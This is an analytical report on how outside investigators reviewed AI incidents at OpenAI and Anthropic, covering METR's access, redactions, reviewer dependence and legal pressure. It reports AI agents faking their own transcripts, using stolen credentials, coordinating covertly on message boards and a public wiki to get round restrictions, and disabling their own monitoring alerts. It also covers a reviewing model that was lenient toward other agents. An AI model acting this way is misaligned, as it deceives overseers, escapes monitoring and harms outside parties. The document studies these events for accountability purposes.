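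The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August but had offered to do without it if their report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the data would take substantial time to put together. On 12 August, it sent them the results of its own check and invited them back to see a fuller set of transcripts. This time it picked the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, so the investigators knew exactly how it had chosen them. They repeated their test and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set.

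The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests. Still, transcripts are the main evidence in an AI incident, and an earlier search for deception had missed the faking. The extra data also corrected a basic misreading. The investigators had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of some project, but it was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

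If OpenAI had kept to two days, the outside report would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity and mentioned neither discovery. OpenAI deserves credit for going beyond its plan. The investigators may also have had some leverage, because they were going to tell readers how much was missing. For an investigator who cannot demand records, the freedom to publish such limitations may be the best substitute.

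Six days was still a short time for the investigators, who ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts and had no time to take in much of the analysis from three of them, including one about agents evading security checks. They also had to take OpenAI's word on several points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which the investigators saw one transcript.

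Wijk and colleagues could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out reruns like those Anthropic later did with Mythos 5. The investigators could report what the agents wrote about their reasons but had little means of testing it.

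### A participant as research assistant

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. OpenAI had supplied the free credits to run it, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Some of the resulting problems were ordinary mistakes. One copy of Sol overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, Sol was often biased towards the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.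 When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the original write-up might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They didn't notice any lies but weren't confident that they would have. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers worried that reading about this might lead it to do so again.

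These weaknesses matter most for findings that something did *not* happen. The report's most reassuring result, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, comes from searches that Sol carried out. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they are hardly neutral. Findings about what did happen are more secure because a person can check them, for example by reading a message that Sol reports an agent posted. Sol's searches also indicated that about 700 of the other agents had joined the attack and that none had tried to warn a human, which is some evidence that Sol wasn't trying to protect them.

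The report doesn't explain whether the investigators could have used another company's model. Such a model would have made its own mistakes but had less in common with the agents under investigation. OpenAI might well have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe in general the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Between 2 and 24 August, it also sent four rounds of comments on the drafts that went beyond redactions and factual corrections. In response, the investigators changed the drafts' "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

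METR puts a *redaction summary statement* at the top of its reports to tell readers what they are missing because of redactions. The statement in the OpenAI report says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would describe each important redaction. If they had failed to agree on one, readers would have learned of it from the statement. METR had used nearly the same wording for the statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers.

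The statement is valuable because a company can no longer remove a central piece of evidence while the report still looks complete. But it covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which depend on the scope of the investigation. OpenAI cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used, which may be the most interesting passage in the report for a reader who wants to know why the model behaved as it did. The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope, so the investigators had no conclusion about it that the cut could affect. A narrow scope therefore makes the assurance easier to give. The statement also doesn't cover changes of tone.

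OpenAI's other restriction was a limit of thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. The private version of the report had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased many of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the model's. But the models' reasoning is often cryptic, and a paraphrase conceals how much the writer had to guess. One passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were so unsure what the agent meant that they left it out, because a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision". OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for the limit. Competitors can learn something from a model's raw reasoning, though another seventy short excerpts would presumably not have helped them much.

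Companies have asked for more control than this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or to veto its publication entirely. It used neither right, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write with it in mind.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR's terms for investigating the Claude incidents look better. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Employees would normally risk a lot by sharing such information with outsiders, so this permission may be more useful than access to more documents. METR would cover all four incidents, including the one from January, which Anthropic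 had not yet studied in depth.

Anthropic also wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but under the agreement, any extension needs the consent of both sides.

The announcement did not cover who would control the text. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, along with company hardware and office space. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some material, including customer data, some details of model architecture and privileged information. The exception for privileged information could matter a great deal after an incident if lawyers take part in the internal review, as they did at OpenAI.

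Even when an investigator has good access, the public may not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that report, which sounds broader than the limits announced in October. METR was at least free to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

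METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November, so the two sides may have extended the agreement or still be negotiating the text. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, notes that METR's November report on research was separate from its work on the hacking incidents. Until the incident report appears, the results of the eight weeks at Anthropic can't be compared with those of the six days at OpenAI.

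### Does dependence soften reviews?

Many critics think these investigators will not be independent however much the terms improve. CNA mentions concern among researchers and evaluators that the leading developers can influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. The argument is that developers admit investigators only when they want to and will not invite back one who has embarrassed them, so investigators, who know this, write softer reviews than the evidence warrants.

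Both investigations did depend on voluntary access. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, and Anthropic can decline to extend its agreement. Investigators with legal powers would not depend on a company's consent in this way, and neither does a body that has its own records. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation, was running its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026 when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) investigated the model's behaviour, while Anthropic analysed it separately. The institute needed nobody's permission to read its own logs, but it also had a reputation to protect because its test set-up had failed too.

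There is much less public evidence that developers shut out harsh reviewers, and recent events are weak evidence that they don't. Anthropic widened METR's access in October, after METR had published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is too soon to know whether METR will face any consequences for this.

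If reviewers were already holding back, one would also expect no known exclusions. A developer that disliked a report wouldn't have to ban anyone, either. After the next incident, it could offer two days on site and no return visits, or call a different group, and outsiders would never learn why.

Developers do have one reason to prefer a strict reviewer, since praise from a lenient one is worth little. But that reason holds only if readers can tell a strict reviewer from a lenient one, and most readers of a report on 1,300 confidential transcripts can't.

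The best evidence that investigators soften their reviews is a footnote by investigators themselves. Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they were aware during the investigation that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

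Publishing this was unusually candid. It also shows that dependence affected the report, though readers can't tell which judgment calls were involved. The investigators feared that developers in general would learn to keep outsiders away, which is a broader motive than protecting METR's own access, but the effect on the text is much the same for readers.

Their assurance about the conclusions is no doubt sincere, but people in the experiments by Moore and his colleagues also sincerely underestimated their own bias. In the same experiments, the hope of future business did not significantly change that bias, which counts against the simplest form of the dependence argument. If that applies here, whether METR will want another invitation matters less than whether its staff came to see the incident from OpenAI's point of view. They did not work for OpenAI, but they spent six days in its offices,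 depended on its researchers to explain the data, and thanked them repeatedly.

The investigators mainly reply that a company that lets outsiders examine its failures should not come off worse than one that hides them. If a report is harsh enough, every developer could conclude that it is better off hiding its failures. They also believe the work set "an excellent precedent". Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of how the agents behaved. The outside report explained the agents' motive better than OpenAI's technical report did. It also disclosed nearly all the weaknesses in its scope, data and methods that critics have since held against it.

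Critics answer that OpenAI gained a reputation for openness from the outside investigation while exposing only a narrow part of the incident. Some think the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that the agents' message boards went back to May and that they could not pursue this. Their withdrawal would have been news, and OpenAI might have offered them more access to avoid it. It might equally have published its own report and waited for interest to fade. Which was more likely depends on how much OpenAI needed METR's name on the investigation, which only OpenAI knows.

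The investigators could hardly have understated the number of transcripts with faked records without falsifying a result. They had far more freedom to soften the report through how prominently they placed a finding, which adjectives they used and how warmly they thanked the company, and they adjusted "emphasis" and "tone", among other things, after OpenAI's comments. Readers can therefore reasonably trust the report's counts more than its praise for the company. They could judge the softening for themselves if OpenAI let METR publish the 1 August draft and the comments that followed.

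## Commissioned reviews and what the public gets to see

At OpenAI, METR investigated an event and had to find out what the agents had done. Companies also ask outsiders for narrower reviews, which check whether the evidence supports the case a company has already made in a document or its explanation of a decision. These reviews are quicker than an investigation, and any disagreement is easy to identify because the claims are on record. But a reviewer who tests the claims in a document can miss whatever the company left out. For example, a reviewer who checked the invented company's account of the deleted backups sentence by sentence would have passed it.

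Readers can assess a commissioned review by asking whether the reviewer saw enough to judge, whether they disagreed with the company, and whether the public learned of any disagreement. A reviewer can see a great deal and disagree strongly but still be unable to publish the reasons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, agreed that the risk was low and judged the redactions justified on balance. They were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR thought the missing details, mostly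 about training, would have helped competitors and added little to the public's understanding.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its judgment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been sincere, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have corrected it if METR hadn't asked for details.

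Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR disclosed these totals, but readers can't see the earlier draft, so they can't tell how good Anthropic's case was before outside review.

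Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it doubted the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for harmful goals, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from such tests.

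In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the risk report's five redactions and suggested that a passage Anthropic had removed for "public safety reasons" was also about the company's operational security. But METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had given METR privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but the risk report gave no sign that this information existed. They know about it only because METR published it.

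In May, METR was more critical of another risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted this conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

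Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company had based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

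Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and opening lines, that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher level of danger, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees still gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could lower the result but could hardly raise it.

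### Why METR published two versions

METR shows a company its criticisms before publication, and the company may then correct its report. Reviewing only the corrected report would leave readers unaware of the mistakes, while reviewing only the original would mean criticising sentences that readers can no longer find. In March and again in May, METR therefore published both an original review and an updated one. METR (2026) recommends the original review because it covers the report as METR first received it.

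In May the two versions gave quite different impressions of how Anthropic had handled its evidence. In the original, METR raised a significant issue with Anthropic's counting the missing survey answer as a "no". In the updated review, METR had no issue with the presentation of the evidence, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. METR also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had made the result sound slightly stronger by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements in the survey question. An appendix to the updated review explains both changes, but a reader who saw only the summary would probably think that Anthropic had reported the survey accurately from the start.

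In March the main ratings differed in one row between the two versions. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its usual training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. METR had originally objected that Anthropic considered mainly one source of such goals, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), although they might also arise in other stages of training. It left this objection out of the update. Some wording also became milder. METR first wrote that the changes in training since the previous model "are significant enough" to undermine reassurance based on that model's good behaviour, then changed this to "plausibly significant enough".

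Readers of METR's report on OpenAI's agents could not see small changes like these, because those drafts stayed private. Anthropic's revisions may have justified all the March changes, but anyone who doubts it can compare the two texts.

Anthropic could veto the May review, as it could the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but METR was free throughout to say that the May review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could have noticed that a promised review never appeared. METR's report on four developers, published the same month, did not need the companies' approval. METR called this an improvement on its earlier arrangements, but warned that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

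### What the company has not found

In October 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic's statements that it had found no concerning incidents would not be very convincing.

The next year's events supported this advice. In March 2026, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had caused one of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in September. METR's statement was still true, because that incident happened during testing, but Anthropic had written its risk report and METR had reviewed it, apparently without either knowing about some of the most relevant evidence on how the model behaved.

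METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Nobody has suggested that the company answered dishonestly, but it had not yet searched the transcripts. An outside reviewer of a document depends on what the company knows as well as what it is willing to share. When a reviewer's conclusion relies on the absence of incidents, readers therefore need to know who looked for them and where.

### Wide access, heavy redaction

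METR had also complained in May that Anthropic considered only the full automation of research. AI might greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, and this could be dangerous too. METR's November 2026 study of the pace of research at Anthropic examined this possibility.

METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the material it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. These covered a wide range of topics that METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance, excluding some particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

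METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, which came from informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

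METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

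The second reason is a good one, because if certain methods double the speed of AI research, a report that describes them may spread them. But a company could use the same reason to justify removing almost anything from a study like this, and here it coincided with Anthropic's commercial interest. The reason also applies only to publication, since a government body could read the full report without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report.

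For now, the public has METR's estimate and only part of the reasoning behind it. METR conceded that people must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

It is also unclear whether the finding helped or hurt the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Rapid progress might alarm regulators but please investors. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the estimate is therefore weaker evidence of candour than an admission that could only have hurt the company.

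METR made a more clearly unwelcome finding in its separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had welcomed that report as a moderately positive update, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR could partly test this assumption because it saw a private version of the report and other internal data. According to NDTV, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

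Anthropic wrote in August that it did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That statement is compatible with METR's later estimate of a doubling, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared progress in October with progress in earlier years. METR's criticism of the public report is stronger evidence that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, because it concerns what was happening at the time. Only someone with access to the company's private data could have made that criticism.

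### Anthropic's model as a reviewer

Anthropic has also had one of its own models review its risk report, with access to the company's internal messages and documents. In one respect, this access is better than what METR had for its three earlier reviews, when it worked from material that Anthropic sent and could then ask for more. A model can search thousands of messages for things that nobody thought to mention, such as an engineer's complaint to a colleague that a sentence in the draft was misleading. An outside reviewer would want to see such a complaint but would not know to ask for it.

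However, the model is not independent. Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions, decided which messages it could read and controlled what happened to its review. It might also be too lenient, as GPT-5.6 Sol often was when it read transcripts for METR. In a risk report, Anthropic also argues that its models don't have dangerous hidden goals. If the reviewing model did have such goals, it might approve the report because of them, so its approval is least useful if Anthropic is wrong, which is when an accurate review matters most.

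The model's criticisms can still be valuable. If it finds a document that contradicts the risk report, a person can check by reading the document, even if the model is biased towards Anthropic. Anthropic could test how well the model finds problems by adding misleading sentences to a draft and counting how many it catches. It could also let outside reviewers write the instructions and read the model's full answers, which would combine the model's access with at least some of the reviewers' independence.

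### WilmerHale and the removal of Sam Altman

METR's readers could at least read the reviewer's own words, but when a law firm reviewed the OpenAI board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman, the public got only OpenAI's summary.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee of two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced the results in a few paragraphs and said that Altman was rejoining the board.

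WilmerHale seems to have seen a lot of evidence. According to OpenAI's summary, it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including some with the former directors. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributes the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticises the old board for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It doesn't describe Altman's conduct or address whether he had misled the board.

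Later accounts were more specific. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. In October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before the removal. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

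Sutskever's testimony also exposed weaknesses in the case against Altman. Much of the memo's evidence came from one other executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. This fits WilmerHale's reported criticism that the board acted without a full inquiry. Toner and Sutskever both took part in removing Altman and had reasons to defend or at least explain the decision, so their accounts do not establish that he lied.

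Every sentence of OpenAI's summary may be accurate, since directors can distrust what an executive tells them about safety checks without thinking that any product is unsafe. But "a breakdown in trust" could describe a clash of personalities, and readers would not have guessed from it that the directors had a long memo accusing their chief executive of lying. If WilmerHale examined that accusation thoroughly and rejected it, as it may have, the summary deprived Altman of a useful defence and the public of an answer. The details came out because of a lawsuit and might otherwise have stayed private for decades.

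### How much assurance these reviews provide

"Independent review" can therefore mean anything from reading a document to spending months inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

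The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice in January 2026. It recommends level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors, including three METR staff members, work for organisations that carry out or promote such reviews, so they have an interest in the subject. But they rated existing work in their own field no higher than the lowest level.

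None of the reviews of Anthropic or OpenAI came with a level attached, so the placements below are approximate.

| Review | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | 1 | Relied heavily on Anthropic's answers and one interview; covered one kind of risk |
| METR, March and May 2026 | 1 | More questions answered, but still a review of Anthropic's own case for particular models |
| METR, November 2026 study | Between 1 and 2 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, but on the pace of research alone |
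| Anthropic's model | None | Wide access, but not a third party |
| WilmerHale, 2024 | None | Wide access, but a review of one decision about an executive, not an audit of safety |

The levels measure how sure the auditor can be, not how much the public can check. METR's November study has the highest placement in the table, but Anthropic removed more of the important evidence from it than from any of METR's earlier reviews. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version if the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Readers of a heavily redacted audit would then know that someone with power over the company had seen the rest. Sending the full report only to the board would be less reassuring, as the WilmerHale review shows.

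The paper also proposes rules for the auditors. They should disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and work under standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable reviewer. They should let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Under another proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any assumption failed. A serious incident would also trigger a new review. If these rules had been in force in September 2026, Anthropic's disclosure of the January incident would have reopened METR's March conclusion about Opus 4.6.

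## How commercial, legal and reputational pressure reaches the staff

A serious incident can prompt a new outside review only if somebody inside the company has investigated and recorded it. Pressure can discourage staff from investigating, writing down what they find, or publishing it. A court or regulator may later obtain a document that the company kept to itself, but only if staff wrote one.

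Pressure often leaves evidence, such as a contract, a letter from a prosecutor or a launch date. Its effect is harder to show, because people rarely record why they left something out. Accounts of OpenAI's wiki incident mix documents, anonymous testimony and guesses about motive, and readers need to distinguish between them.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in a decade when OpenAI's agents found it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the first agent wrote there on 24 May 2026, and roughly 17,000 posts followed under more than 3,700 names. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes the agents as working on a test of web research. They used the wiki to pass one another answers, predict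 questions and share ways around OpenAI's restrictions. In June a moderator started deleting the pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site, and the agents' edits stopped the next day.

OpenAI made no announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for stray agents. They published a report with two colleagues on 4 September. Reuters had seen the report in advance and ran a story the same day, and NDTV carried it.

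Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody at the company had known since 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the story. Public evidence doesn't show when senior people found out. If the staff who looked at the wiki in June didn't tell them until later, both accounts could be true, and OpenAI had another failure of escalation, like the one after the late-May sighting of an agent using a message board. If senior people knew in June, they stayed silent from the start.

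Four people also told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agents' behaviour, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. This is the most serious allegation in the story because it concerns what the company investigated as well as what it announced. OpenAI replied: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

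The denial covers only the legal team and "the incident", not the other people who allegedly resisted or a wider inquiry. A lawyer could have supported a thorough investigation of one incident and still advised against adding others, perhaps because a limited inquiry finishes sooner or because a wider one would produce more evidence for someone suing the company. Reuters doesn't report what reasons the advisers gave. Having four sources strengthens the allegation, but readers can't tell whether all of them saw the resistance themselves.

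OpenAI complained, fairly, that neither Reuters nor the researchers had let it see the report before publication. The next day it explained that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications and in the documents that accompany new models. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing in the same statement that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". OpenAI didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known and why it had waited.

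This explanation is plausible. OpenAI had disclosed similar behaviour before, and it had little obvious reason to hide an odd episode on a nearly inactive website weeks after admitting to something much worse. But it had not mentioned the wiki when it had at least one good opportunity to do so. On 10 August, Representative Casar had asked OpenAI, among other things, how often its models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) complained two days later that the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" only in a footnote, and did not describe or count them.

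The footnote could refer to the wiki, to the agents' first escape onto the internet in late May, or to both. It shows that whoever drafted the reply knew of relevant events before July and told Congress almost nothing about them. The footnote is written evidence, unlike the claims of Reuters' sources, but it doesn't show who decided to say so little or why.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). If OpenAI sent the report before 4 September, it had judged the episode serious enough to tell a regulator while keeping it from the public. If the report came later, the press may have prompted it.

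### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI published its promised process for reporting misalignment on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide which cases flagged by employees need further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. These leaders should recognise an important case more readily than a publicist would, but they work for the company and have a lot of discretion until OpenAI produces the "more objective" criteria it plans to develop with other developers and regulators. OpenAI is also working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

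The oldest case in the first batch of reports dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. The next disclosure was much faster. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened or switched off alerts from a system that monitors them. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the two incidents to 3 and 6 October. OpenAI did not guess at a cause and said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation", as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

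That was an easier case than the wiki, because OpenAI listed no outside parties affected by the agents. When the framework came out, CNA noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Complex cases have no deadline, so OpenAI could still handle a similar intrusion slowly without breaking its own rules.

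### Where each pressure acts

The allegations about the wiki mainly concern lawyers and publicity. Staff also have shares, launch dates and careers to think about, and these can affect an account at different stages.

| Pressure | What staff investigate | What they write down | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Alleged at OpenAI, which denies it | Strong evidence from cybersecurity | Likely, since lawyers edit public accounts |
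| Shares and a coming sale | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Documented threat to leavers' shares until 2024 |
| Launch dates | Less time for tests, according to OpenAI staff | Little evidence | Delays, by OpenAI's own account |
| Communications review | Indirect, if researchers avoid unwelcome topics | Softer drafts | Documented at Google, alleged at OpenAI |
| Career risk and loyalty | Concerns that nobody raises get no inquiry | Likely but hard to observe | Staff who speak out often do so anonymously |

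### Lawyers and written findings

OpenAI had good reason to fear lawsuits when officials were reportedly keeping the wiki episode quiet. In a letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve all material, including internal reviews, on the Hugging Face break-in and on any earlier case of its models entering a system without permission. They also wanted any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing.

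The letter protects existing documents, because a company that destroys evidence after such a request risks penalties in court. It may also discourage staff from writing new ones, since an engineer who wrote a frank memo about the wiki in August would arguably have added to the material the states had asked OpenAI to keep. The pressure is documented, but there is no public evidence that any engineer held back because of it.

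Companies can reduce the risk of a review being used against them in court by bringing in lawyers. Legal privilege can cover work prepared for litigation, but not the underlying facts. If staff ignored an alarm, a plaintiff can demand the alarm log and question the staff under oath. Privilege may still protect an expert's written opinion that they should have acted. That opinion would be useful to a plaintiff, but the company also needs it to improve.

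A US court case over a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One made lawyers more cautious. The security firm Mandiant had written a report on the breach under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Lawyers learned that a report is harder to protect from disclosure if it is useful to the business and many people read it.

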